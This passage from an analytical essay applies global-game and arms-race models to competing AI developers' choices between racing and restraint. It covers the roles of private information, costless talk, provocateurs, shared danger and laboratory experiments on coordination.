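A global game can handle players with different stakes, but the game stops being a stag hunt if the players differ too much. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equally capable states have two stable outcomes for any C between 1.6 and 8.9. If the frontrunner would win 73 percent of the time when both choose the same policy, that range shrinks to between 2.8 and 4.3, and above about 79 percent it disappears. At 88 percent, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner is likely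 to win anyway and mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe, while cutting corners gives the laggard its best chance of winning.

The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which suggests that they are equal enough for a stag hunt, but the model provides no way to convert months into odds. Other differences could matter too. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how the willingness to cut corners depends on relative technical knowledge, how much safety reduces performance, and the enmity between competitors. Two companies with equally good models could still have very different values of c if one especially feared the other winning.

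There are also more than two developers. Unanimous restraint is harder to achieve in a larger group, and models of contests give another reason why larger numbers favor racing. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter the market. In Gan's model, laboratories also push harder when there are more of them, at least when the total hazard at a given level of research effort stays the same.

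### What developers know privately

Developers keep at least two kinds of secret. One is what they learn from tests about how their models misbehave, which is evidence about a danger they share. The other is how far their own research has advanced. This is specific to each company, and rivals may learn little about one company's lead from their own progress. Doubts about such a lead, like the hunters' separate chances of finding a hare, do not build on one another.

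Most formal work on AI races includes at most the second kind. The lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model hides a rival's progress but not the hazard. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave players' individual beliefs about it, which may differ, to future work. They expect such beliefs to affect whether a moratorium is rational but don't say in which direction.

The closest model to a global game is in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), where two AI laboratories each have a private warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear losing their position in the race, both set too high a risk threshold for acting, so they fail to act jointly even when the warnings are compelling. Similarly, some developers in a global game see a real danger but still race because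 their signals are below the cutoff.

In a global game, players receive signals that nobody can tamper with. In the early-warning model, however, a laboratory can disclose evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe, and a rival that suspects this will discount even evidence that was disclosed honestly. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it for itself, so the developers who could most easily convince each other would be those who already knew nearly the same things.

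## When does the single prediction fail?

Even if two developers met every condition of the global game, the cutoff at c/2 would depend on the kind of doubt the model gives them. Other kinds of small doubt lead to other outcomes, and if the developers watch each other's conduct, both restraint and racing may again be possible.

### A different small doubt

Economists call an action rationalizable if it survives the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. When θ = 4, c = 10 and both developers know this, racing and restraint are both rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that, for each action, some slight change in the players' beliefs then makes it the only rationalizable one. The new beliefs match the old ones almost exactly through as many levels of "A believes that B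 believes" as we choose, and differ substantially only at higher levels.

They illustrate this with a pair of electronic mail games, which fit the developers' payoffs once c is scaled up to 10. In one game, θ is either 4 or −4, and the developers race no matter how many messages get through, as before. In the other, θ is either 4 or 12. At 12, the danger is so great that a developer restrains even if its rival races. The two values are equally likely, A observes which one is true, and A's computer sends a message only if θ is 4. Each message has a 50 percent chance of failing to arrive.

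If B hears nothing, there is a 2/3 chance that θ is 12 and A restrains. B's payoff from restraint is 12 in that case and at least −6 otherwise, so the expected payoff is at least 6 and B restrains. If A sends a message and hears nothing back, there is a 2/3 chance that B has heard nothing and restrains. A's expected payoff from restraint is then at least 4 × 2/3 − 6 × 1/3, or about 0.7, so A restrains. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both restrain however many messages arrive.

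After 20 messages, a developer in either game knows that θ is 4, knows that its rival knows this, and so on through about 20 levels. Its knowledge at those levels does not reveal which game it is in, yet it races in one and restrains in the other. The claim that uncertainty selects racing at θ = 4 therefore holds only for certain kinds of uncertainty.

Weinstein and Yildiz make the same point with a public signal that, like the one described earlier, moves the cutoff even though it provides almost no evidence. In their example with c = 10, developers who know that θ is very close to 4 race if the public signal is 4 and restrain if it is 6.

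### How far the objection reaches

The theorem requires every action to be dominant at some possible value of θ. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, calls this condition an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings, because it relaxes all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs. For AI developers, the condition fails if there is no upper dominance region, meaning no value of θ at which restraint is dominant. Small doubts could then make racing, but never restraint, the only outcome.

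Kajii and Morris gave another reply in their 1997 work on robust equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz compare beliefs at the moment players choose, while Kajii and Morris also consider how probable the original payoffs were from the start. In both mail games, θ had only a 50 percent chance of being 4. By Kajii and Morris's stricter standard, nearby doubts can make racing, but not restraint, the only outcome at θ = 4.

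Racing is the robust outcome at θ = 4 because a developer races if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to race, but needs 60 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to restrain. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that both developers know that θ is 4. The earlier bound on common p-belief then implies that this fact is common 0.4-belief at least 97 percent of the time, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium outcome in all those cases, however the developers get their information. Restraint is not robust in this way, since a 1 percent chance of slight danger was enough to eliminate it in the earlier mail game. When θ is above c/2, restraint is the robust outcome instead.

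The right standard for AI developers is debatable. Weinstein and Yildiz argue that most real situations never had a starting point at which everyone agreed on the odds. That seems true of rival laboratories, which formed their views of the danger separately. If so, the stricter standard excludes some doubts they might really have.

### Which developer is more alarmed?

The standard result depends on developers' rank beliefs. A developer's rank belief is the probability it assigns to being more alarmed than its rival, meaning that its estimate of θ is higher. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Common belief foundations of global games* that only one action is rationalizable when players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs. If everyone knows that all rank beliefs are 1/2, that action is the risk-dominant one, as Morris (2019) explains in *Coordination and Incomplete Information*.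 Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) extended the condition from finitely many players to infinitely many in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*.

The earlier argument for a cutoff at c/2 therefore works without any signals or errors, as long as both dominance regions exist. Different rank beliefs move the cutoff. Suppose every developer thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is more alarmed than its rival, and everyone knows this. At the cutoff, a developer then expects its rival to restrain with probability only 1/3, and the cutoff rises to 2c/3. With c = 10 and θ = 6, both race although restraint is risk-dominant. Something like this could happen among AI developers if, as Tan argues, many of them believe they are more careful than their rivals. Rank beliefs have the opposite effect in the mail game with θ = 12. A developer waiting for a reply thinks there is a 2/3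 chance that its rival is one step closer to the case where restraint is dominant, so it restrains at θ = 4.

Morris and Shin (2007), in an early draft also called *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, show that there is still a single prediction if rank beliefs stay constant or fall as estimates rise. They compare falling rank beliefs to the reasoning of a student who gets a high score and concludes that the exam was easy and others did even better. The single prediction can fail when rank beliefs rise steeply, so that alarmed developers think themselves unusually alarmed and calm ones think themselves unusually calm. A precise public signal has this effect because each developer judges whether its own estimate is high or low by comparing it with the signal.

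A large surprise can bring rank beliefs back towards 1/2. In *Crises* (2019), Morris and Yildiz study players who each experience the sum of a shared shock and a personal one but cannot separate them. Suppose a developer's estimate of the danger jumps by ten times the size of a typical personal shock. If shared shocks follow a normal distribution of similar width, the developer is almost certain that its rival is less alarmed. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, which makes huge shocks much more common, the developer attributes most of the jump to the shared shock and believes there is a 44 percent chance that its rival is even more alarmed.

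The speed of change can therefore matter as well as the level of danger. When c = 10, restraint becomes the only rationalizable choice if θ jumps from 2 to 6 in a single large shock. If θ reaches 6 in small steps, the developers may keep racing because each still expects the other to. This result holds only if each developer learns of the shock mainly from its own evidence and if extreme values are more likely for shared shocks than for developer-specific ones.

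Morris does not think rank beliefs are an all-purpose way to choose between equilibria. He concedes that "we must make some common knowledge assumptions to get anywhere". He defends the one about rank beliefs on the grounds that researchers can state it openly and check it directly.

### Information from visible releases

The public signals considered so far came from outside the game. Angeletos and Werning (2006) studied markets whose prices combine traders' private information. Morris and Shin explain in their 2007 draft that more accurate private information makes the public price in such markets more accurate too, so the single prediction fails once the private signals are accurate enough.

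Visible releases and delays could play a similar role for AI developers. Suppose c = 1 and a public record of them is always 10 percent as precise as the developers' private signals. At a private precision of 100, the public precision is 10 and there is only one equilibrium. Once private precision passes about 1,200, the public record exceeds the precision limit for a single equilibrium, and both restraint and racing can again be equilibria. If the public precision had stayed at 10, better private information would have made the single prediction more secure.

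Release dates differ from market prices, however. Well-informed traders place larger bets, so their knowledge affects prices more than trades made for unrelated reasons do. Well-informed developers have no similar way to give their knowledge more weight in release dates. A developer may delay a model because it is short of chips, and if such reasons cause a fixed amount of variation, release dates can never become very precise evidence about θ.

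### A costly move by a regulator or leader

*Signaling in a global game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) examined a policymaker whose costly action reveals something about what it knows. Suppose a regulator knows θ, values mutual restraint at θ, and can hold a public inspection that costs it 3 and has no direct effect on the developers. The developers observe θ with tiny private errors, and c = 10.

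This game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the developers ignore inspections, so the regulator never holds one, and the usual cutoff of 5 applies. In another, the developers restrain after an inspection and, without one, race unless θ is above 8. The regulator then inspects whenever θ is roughly between 3 and 8. Everyone can infer from an inspection that θ is at least 3, so each developer wants to restrain if its rival does.

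At θ = 4, the second pattern leads to restraint that the developers would not otherwise have reached. At θ = 6, the regulator has to inspect, at a cost of 3, to get restraint that it would have had without inspecting under the first pattern. This is the "policy trap" of the paper's subtitle, in which the developers' expectations determine what the regulator has to do. Some predictions hold under both patterns. For example, the regulator never inspects when θ is below 3, because restraint would be worth less to it than the cost of inspecting.

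A leading developer can be in the same position as the regulator. When Anthropic delayed training its next model until January, rivals could take the delay as a cue to slow down or as one company's scheduling decision. If rivals usually see such delays as scheduling decisions, a leader has less reason to delay.

### Repeated rounds

In *Dynamic global games of regime change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let players attack a regime repeatedly. If the regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. This can remove the dominance region in which an attack was sure to succeed, and there can again be several equilibria as players gather new private information.

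AI developers can learn from past rounds in a similar way. Suppose θ = 7, c = 10, and private errors are at most 1. Both developers restrain in the first round, so each learns that the other's signal was above 5, and it becomes common knowledge that θ is above 4. Competition then intensifies and c rises to 16. Without the first round, the cutoff would be 8 and both would race. But both now know that θ cannot be below 0, so elimination from below cannot start. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, alongside the one with a cutoff of 8.

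A year of racing without a disaster could have the opposite effect. If everyone concluded from it that θ was below c, elimination from above could not start, and mutual racing would remain an equilibrium even for θ well above c/2. These effects of past rounds may fade if θ can change unpredictably, because extreme values then become possible again.

The objection from slight changes in belief is even more sweeping for games that continue indefinitely. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* that a slight change in beliefs can make any given payoffs the only possible result, provided the players can achieve them together and each gets at least what it could secure on its own.

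### More than two speeds

With two developers and two actions, a developer at the cutoff only needs to know whether its rival's signal is higher than its own. If the developers can choose among several speeds, the distance between their signals matters too. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found in 2003 that the surviving outcome can then depend on the shape of the error distribution.

If errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, there is a 12.5 percent chance that the rival's signal is more than 1 above the developer's. If the errors are almost always close to either −1 or 1, the chance is about 25 percent. A rival might slow down slightly at signals just above the developer's, but stop completely only at much higher ones. The two error distributions then give different chances of a complete stop, and the difference remains when all the errors shrink in proportion.

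This problem affects predictions about pacing, where developers choose a speed, and predictions for groups of developers with different stakes. It does not affect the earlier cutoffs for groups that need unanimous restraint, because those developers have identical payoffs and only two actions. Morris and Yildiz credit Frankel and colleagues with proving that the risk-dominant action is selected in such games.

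### Watching a rival prepare

A different kind of small disturbance can favor the outcome that both developers prefer. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies players who know the payoffs and get a noisy view of each other's preparations. In its version of the stag hunt, a developer that races does better if its rival restrains than if its rival races too. Suppose each developer's payoff is 10 if both restrain, 8 if it races alone, 6 if both race, and 1 if it restrains alone. Racing is risk-dominant, since a developer must be more than 71 percent sure that its rival will restrain before restraint is the better choice.

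Each developer prepares for either restraint or racing, sees some evidence of the other's preparations, and decides whether to go ahead. The plans take effect only if both agree; otherwise the developers start again after a short delay. Each also occasionally prepares for restraint by accident. A developer can therefore prepare for restraint every time and refuse to go ahead until its rival appears to have done the same. If this evidence is accurate and delays do little harm, waiting for the rival to prepare for restraint by accident is better than mutual racing. Every equilibrium then ends in mutual restraint with a probability close to 1.

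Guaranteeing restraint can require very accurate scouting and very low restart costs. Suppose accidents happen 5 percent of the time. If scouting is 99.99 percent accurate and each restart costs 0.01 percent of the payoff, Kuhle's formula guarantees mutual restraint at least 98 percent of the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy and a restart cost of 0.1 percent, the guarantee falls to 81 percent. With 99 percent accuracy and a restart cost of 1 percent, the formula no longer guarantees any restraint.

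Kuhle's result also depends on each player's ability to veto the other's plan. If either player can force the plans to take effect at no cost, all the original equilibria return. AI developers currently seem closer to this case, since a company can launch a model without its rivals' consent. Kuhle's result holds again if forcing costs more than the payoff from racing alone, which is 8 in the example. An agreement with large enough penalties might have that effect, but seeing a rival's preparations would not be enough.

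### The conclusions that survive

None of these objections removes the dependence on expectations. Developers with the same payoffs can race or restrain depending on what they believe about each other, and an outsider may be unable to observe those beliefs. Developers also still tend toward the risk-dominant action, though this is only a tendency. Where θ is below c/2, a rare doubt can undermine restraint much more easily than racing, but a lower cost of being left behind can reverse this. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026) still recommends global games to financial policymakers as a disciplined way to judge when an intervention could make a system more stable.

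The exact cutoff is much less certain. Predicting that two AI developers will race at θ = 4.5 and restrain at θ = 5.5 requires evidence that each thinks its rival is about as likely to be more alarmed than itself as less alarmed, and that each knows the other thinks so. Morris suggests testing these rank beliefs directly, in the laboratory or in the real world.

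## What do models of arms races show about mutual fear?

Thomas Schelling described how mutual fear can reinforce itself decades before economists studied global games. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar does, and either might fire first out of fear.

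Two nuclear powers face the same problem if each would gain by striking first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect even if both sides reasoned correctly. In his formal model, the fear begins with false alarms. If one side might attack by mistake, the other has a reason to strike first, which in turn gives the first side more reason to attack. Leaders have to act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, as Schelling (1980) notes, so nobody can rule out an irrevocable action taken on a false alarm.

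### How fear spreads from a few to everyone

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model fear that comes from doubt about a rival's aims rather than from false alarms. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows the financial, political and moral drawbacks it would face if it built, but not those its rival would face. Nearly every country would prefer that neither built, but a few would build no matter what.

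Their game is the same as the one for two AI developers, except that each developer has its own θ, which only it knows and which is independent of its rival's. Suppose c = 10 and each θ is equally likely to take any value from −0.1 to 9. About 1 percent of developers have a θ below 0 and always race. The rest want to choose restraint if their rival does.

A developer restrains only if the chance that its rival races is below θ/c. That chance is at least 1.1 percent, so developers with a θ below 0.11 race. This raises the chance to 2.3 percent, so developers with a θ below 0.23 also race, and then those below 0.36. After 24 steps, the θ below which developers race passes 9. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although in 98 percent of pairs both developers would prefer mutual restraint.

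The fear reaches everyone only if there are always enough developers just above the current boundary. More exactly, the share of developers with a θ below t must be greater than t/c for every value t up to the highest θ. Baliga and Sjöström call a version of this the "multiplier condition". The condition fails if 1 percent of developers always race and the rest have a θ between 3 and 5. A developer with a θ of 3 would accept a 30 percent chance of a racing rival but faces only a 1 percent chance, so the fear stops spreading immediately.

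The hunters' separate chances of finding a hare did not build on one another, but only because the remaining hunters all had the same stakes. When stakes vary widely, independent doubts can build on one another until everyone races.

The fear also has to be mutual. If one developer's θ were above 0.11 and common knowledge, its rival could count on its restraint, and the developer would face only the 1.1 percent chance of a rival that always races. Mutual restraint would again be an equilibrium, although mutual racing would remain one too.

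### Private stakes and a common danger

When stakes are independent, every developer has the same belief about its rival whatever its own θ, which is not the case in the standard global game. The single prediction then comes from large uncertainty about the rival rather than from small errors about a shared danger. Baliga and Sjöström cite a result by Morris and Shin that either enough uncertainty or enough correlation between stakes can produce a single prediction.

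Two developers with θ = 8 and c = 10 restrain in a global game with both dominance regions, but they race in the example above because no developer there has a θ high enough to restrain alone.

If some developers would restrain even if they were alone in doing so, confidence spreads from them while fear spreads from those that always race. Baliga and Sjöström studied this version in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012). If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 11, the two boundaries meet at a cutoff of 5. The cutoff is 8.3 if the range is −5 to 11, and 1 if it is −1 to 19. It depends on how common the developers at each extreme are, and equals c/2 only in special cases.

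Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption of independent types in arms races on the grounds that a leader's taste for prestige, or need to please an important constituency, is specific to that leader. AI developers are probably uncertain both about the danger from the technology, which is largely common to them, and about traits specific to each developer, such as a founder's wish to be first or the patience of a company's investors. A public report on the danger could bring their estimates of it closer together and still leave each unsure whether the other wants to win however great the danger.

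### Why costless talk can work

Every developer wants its rival to restrain, so all of them have a reason to send the same reassuring message. Baliga and Sjöström show that a race is still certain if the more aggressive developers say "Hawk" and the others say "Dove". But they also find an equilibrium in which only a middle group says "Hawk". The table applies this equilibrium to the example with θ between −0.1 and 9, where a developer that races also gains 0.1 if its rival restrains. In the example, 20 percent of developers have a low θ (below about 1.7), 4 percent are in the middle, and 76 percent have a high θ (above about 2.1).

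| Pair of developers | Messages | Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Dove, Dove | Both restrain | 58% |
| One high, one low | Dove, Dove | Only the low one races | 30% |
| Both low | Dove, Dove | Both race | 4% |
| Both middle | Hawk, Hawk | Both restrain | Under 1% |
| One middle, one high or low | Hawk, Dove | Both race | 8% |

Developers in the middle care most about matching their rival's action. They say "Hawk" to find out what it will do, since a rival that also says "Hawk" will restrain and one that says "Dove" will race. Developers with a low θ mainly want their rival to restrain, and "Dove" gives them the best chance of that. Those with a high θ say "Dove" to avoid needless races. After both developers say "Dove", each knows that the other is not in the middle group. Without that group to connect them, fear can't spread between the low and high groups.

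Talk therefore raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 58 percent. If only about one developer in 900 always raced, the figure would be 82 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as such developers become rarer. But some developers will restrain while an insincere Dove races. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this must sometimes happen in any equilibrium where talk prevents an otherwise certain race. The opportunity to talk does not guarantee an improvement, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and races.

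Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels in Britain's dealings with Germany. Winston Churchill's offer of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was sincere, but Germany took a hawkish stance and an arms race followed. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but Hitler later broke the agreement. These cases illustrate the model's strategies but do not test it. They suggest a reason for caution about the 2026 pledges to pace AI development, since a chief executive who intended to race could have made the same pledge.

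### Third parties who profit from fear

Two rivals can calm each other by talking, but an outsider's statements can have the opposite effect. In their 2012 paper, Baliga and Sjöström add a provocateur who wants player A to be aggressive and player B to hold back. Everyone knows what the provocateur wants, but only the provocateur and A know A's type. The provocateur can only make a public statement or gesture. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped spark the Second Intifada.

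Among AI developers, the provocateur could be an investor who wants developer A to race and knows how reluctant A is. A provocation makes developer B more likely to race, which the investor dislikes, so the investor provokes only when doing so will also move A from restraint to racing. B understands this and concludes from the provocation that A will race. B then races too, unless it would choose restraint even if A raced, and A races because it expects B to respond this way.

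Suppose each developer's θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 11, and c = 10. Without the investor, each developer restrains if its θ is above 5, so both restrain in 25 percent of cases. With the investor, a provocation occurs when A's θ is between about 7.7 and 9.2. Silence is harmful too, because B learns from it that A's θ is outside this range, and most developers with a θ below the range will race. After silence, A restrains only if its θ is above 7.7, and B only if its θ is above 8.3. Overall, both restrain in only 3.5 percent of cases.

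The developers can't easily agree to ignore the investor. Whatever it plans to do itself, each wants the other to calm down, so an appeal for calm doesn't reveal the sender's plans. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home. A known pacifist can't reverse the damage in this game, because they would send the calming message whatever A's type was, so B would learn nothing from it.

These results assume that the outsider knows A's type exactly. If the players know that the outsider is sometimes uninformed, silence is less alarming, but an informed provocateur provokes more often.

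### Temptation and fear

A country may attack because it expects to gain from surprising a peaceful neighbor, or because it fears that the neighbor is about to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call these the predatory and pre-emptive motives, and use a global game to separate them in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; final version 2010).

In each period, two groups choose between peace and attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. Permanent peace is worth V. A group gets F if it attacks a peaceful rival, S if it is peaceful when attacked, and W if both attack. When the groups know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible whenever V is at least F, so only the predatory motive matters. When they receive slightly different private signals of the benefits of peace, peace between equals survives only if the loss from attacking a peaceful rival (V − F) is greater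 than the gain from attacking a hostile one (W − S).

In the notation for AI developers, V − F is θ and W − S is c − θ, so the rule is again that θ must exceed c/2. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium above this cutoff, because a group that expects an attack always prefers to attack too.

More weapons make war worse for everyone, so they reduce F and weaken the predatory motive. But they may reduce S much more than they reduce W, which would strengthen the pre-emptive motive. The table gives an example with V = 100.

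| Weapons | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Can peace survive small private doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 90 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Moderate | 85 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Enough to destroy both sides | 5 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 2 | Yes |

With exact knowledge, peace would be possible in all three cases. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this pattern could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fueled civil wars in Africa. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it against data on conflicts.

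Equal strength need not bring peace either. When the groups differ, peace survives if the product of their two values of V − F exceeds the product of their two values of W − S. In the moderate case above, these products are 15 × 15 = 225 and 20 × 20 = 400, so peace fails. If one group becomes much stronger, its F might rise to 95 while its W − S falls to 3, because it has little to fear from its rival. The weaker group might have an F of 40 and a W − S of 5, since it would lose badly whether or not it struck first. The products are then 5 × 60 = 300 and 3 × 5 = 15, so peace can survive. The weaker group must still be strong enough to keep the other's F below 100, or the stronger group will attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked.

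Help that arrives late can also preserve peace. With exact knowledge, a promise to stop a war after some delay encourages aggression, because the attacker expects a shorter war. But the promise also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose, which reduces the pre-emptive motive. Guaranteeing support for AI developers that fall behind their rivals might have a similar effect by reducing c.

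### A danger that both sides share

Mutual fear works in the same way among AI developers as in an arms race. A developer may race because it wants a lead or because it expects its rival to seek one, and only reassurance about the rival can weaken the second motive. The comparison fails when it comes to harm, because weapons harm the rival, while an AI disaster may also harm the developer that caused it.

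Suppose two developers have the payoffs of the moderate case, but racing by either or both also brings a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 40 for each. F falls from 85 to 45, W from 30 to −10, and S from 10 to −30. V − F rises from 15 to 55 while W − S stays at 20, so mutual restraint can now survive. The risk of disaster weakens the temptation to race but leaves the fear unchanged, because a developer that holds back while its rival races faces the same risk as one that races too.

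AI that gives a racer more power over its rival works more like the moderate weapons. If the racer could take the rival's customers for good, or break into its systems, S would fall further than W and the motive to pre-empt would grow. Tan's "saviour premium" would have the same effect on a developer that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. More capable AI can therefore make restraint easier or harder, depending on how much of the added harm falls on both developers and how much only on the one left behind.

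The shared danger also affects whether a developer would back down. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), actions in a conflict are strategic complements if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken, where each side prefers to back down if it expects the other to stand firm. But backing down gives an AI developer little protection if its rival's system could cause the disaster alone, so even the prospect of a very severe disaster may not make it back down.

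### Reassuring those who are behind

A leader could weaken its rivals' fear by convincing them that it would not exploit its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this if it were on course to develop AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Rival states might fear that such AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and might start a war to prevent that. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone this much power, but argue that the fear alone could be dangerous. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment not to use the power, which a state could make while developing AI at full speed.

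They see two obstacles to any such promise. The United States would have to make it before it had the power and keep it after gaining it, when penalties that now seem large might be trivial. Its leaders or their aims could also change.

Following earlier work on international relations, Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

- **Sunk costs** are paid at once, whatever happens later.
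- **Installment costs** are paid later, again whatever happens.
- **Tying hands** means accepting a future cost for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at once but recovered if the promise is kept, as with assets placed in escrow.

Sunk and installment costs can't separate a sincere leader from an aggressive one. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from exploiting its power. It would willingly spend 30 to prevent a war that would stop it from doing so, and having spent the 30 would not affect its later choice. An escrow of 30 would make exploitation less attractive, because the leader would lose the money by breaking its promise, but exploitation would still bring a net gain of 70. The escrow would have to exceed 100 to be credible by itself, and the gains from overwhelming power could be larger than any deposit a government would accept.

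More drastically, the leader could make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help threaten another state. Patell and Guest consider this very difficult. Developers can't yet make their models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. An AI system that refused to help with an attack might still make discoveries the military could use, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

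The task is easier if rivals are uncertain whether such power is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it against them. The signals then need only make a preventive war look worse than waiting. Patell and Guest think that several weak measures might be enough together, such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models' behavior, and building limits into hardware. They offer this as a sketch and have no evidence yet of how rival governments would respond.

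For companies, a similar promise might include sharing safety methods or giving rivals access to a new model. If rivals believed it, they would expect to lose less by being left behind, and they would hold back at a lower θ. Patell and Guest note that they consider threats to particular countries, which may differ from threats to humanity as a whole. Even a leader that everyone trusted not to abuse its power could cause an accident, and its promise would not protect rivals from that.

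## Do people and language models behave as predicted?

Economists have tested global games by paying students to play them. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and the size of the errors, which nobody can do with an industry. If people ignore the cutoff even there, companies may well ignore it too.

### Public and private information about an attack

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels studied a version of the currency attack in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) and describe the design in a working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002). They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona for 25 sessions of 15 players each, and some students took part in two sessions. In each decision, players chose between option A, which paid a fixed amount, and option B, which paid Y points if enough of the 15 players chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was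 equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 90, and when it was higher, fewer players had to choose B for it to pay.

In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. The students couldn't talk to each other. Each made 160 decisions, and after every ten they learned the true values of Y and how many players had chosen B.

For AI developers, B corresponds to restraint and A to racing, because B pays only if enough players choose it. Suppose A pays 20, and B pays Y if at least (80 − Y)/4 players choose it. Students who fully trusted one another would all choose B whenever Y was above 20, the payoff-dominant cutoff. The most cautious students would choose B only if Y was at least 76, because then a single player is enough.

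The global game's cutoff lies in between. A player at the cutoff thinks the number of others choosing B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14. At Y = 44, B needs nine players, so at least eight others have to join. The chance of that is 7/15, so B is worth about 20.5 points, slightly more than A. Just below 44, B needs ten players and is worth only 17.6 points. The table gives the cutoffs for all four versions of the game, assuming the errors in the global game are tiny.

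| Payoff of A | Players B needs at Y = 50 | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Global-game cutoff | Most cautious cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 44 | 76 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 64 | 76 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 33 | 73 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 73 |

Students used cutoffs in every session. When Y was public, their cutoffs fell between the payoff-dominant and the global-game values, and never near the most cautious one. With private signals, the cutoffs were slightly closer to the global-game value. The cutoffs moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed, although Heinemann and colleagues could reject the exact values predicted. So the theory correctly predicted what would make students more or less willing to take the risk, but underestimated how willing they were.

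Public information did not cause instability, as cutoffs varied no more across public sessions than across private ones. They could have varied widely, because with Y public and A paying 20, both outcomes are equilibria over most of the range. Students who saw Y also coordinated faster, succeeded with B more often and earned more. This is bad news for a central bank when B is an attack on its currency, but more encouraging for AI developers, for whom B stands for restraint.

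Each session had either public or private information, so the experiment did not test how players weigh one against the other. The students also had only Y to coordinate on. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer ran an experiment with random signals that had no bearing on the payoffs. Conspicuous public signals of this kind could move players away from the risk-dominant equilibrium. Highly correlated private signals also had some effect, although no equilibrium of the game allows for this. An announcement or a news story might influence AI developers in the same way, even if it contained no new information about the danger.

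### Two players and very accurate signals

There are fewer than fifteen leading AI developers, and smaller groups may behave differently. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter tested Carlsson and van Damme's original theory. According to Heinemann and colleagues, that test showed no significant difference between public and private information, and in both cases play converged to the global game's equilibrium. But that equilibrium was also the most cautious choice in the game, so the subjects may simply have avoided risk.

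Other experiments suggest that pairs can coordinate better than larger groups. In coordination games run by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, pairs reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium even in unfavorable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after coordinating successfully in another version of the game.

*Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020) challenges the theory most directly. When Szkup and Trevino varied the precision of players' private signals, the players' cutoffs moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. When signals became very precise, players came close to the equilibrium that was best for everyone, although Carlsson and van Damme's theorem predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium in exactly this case of very small errors.

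Szkup and Trevino attribute this to "sentiments", or biases in how players perceive their uncertainty about each other. In the developers' game with c = 10, a developer that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to restrain would restrain at any θ above 2, instead of only above 5. Such optimism can therefore remove most of the range in which the theory predicts racing, while pessimism would extend that range.

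A more recent experiment, reported in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), compared a simple game with a version in which one person decides alone. Subjects acquired too much information in both versions, but they relied too heavily on their private information only when another player was involved. In theory, players who need to coordinate should give extra weight to what everyone knows. If AI developers trust their own tests too much, public reports will do less to coordinate their choices than the theory suggests.

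### An AI race in the laboratory

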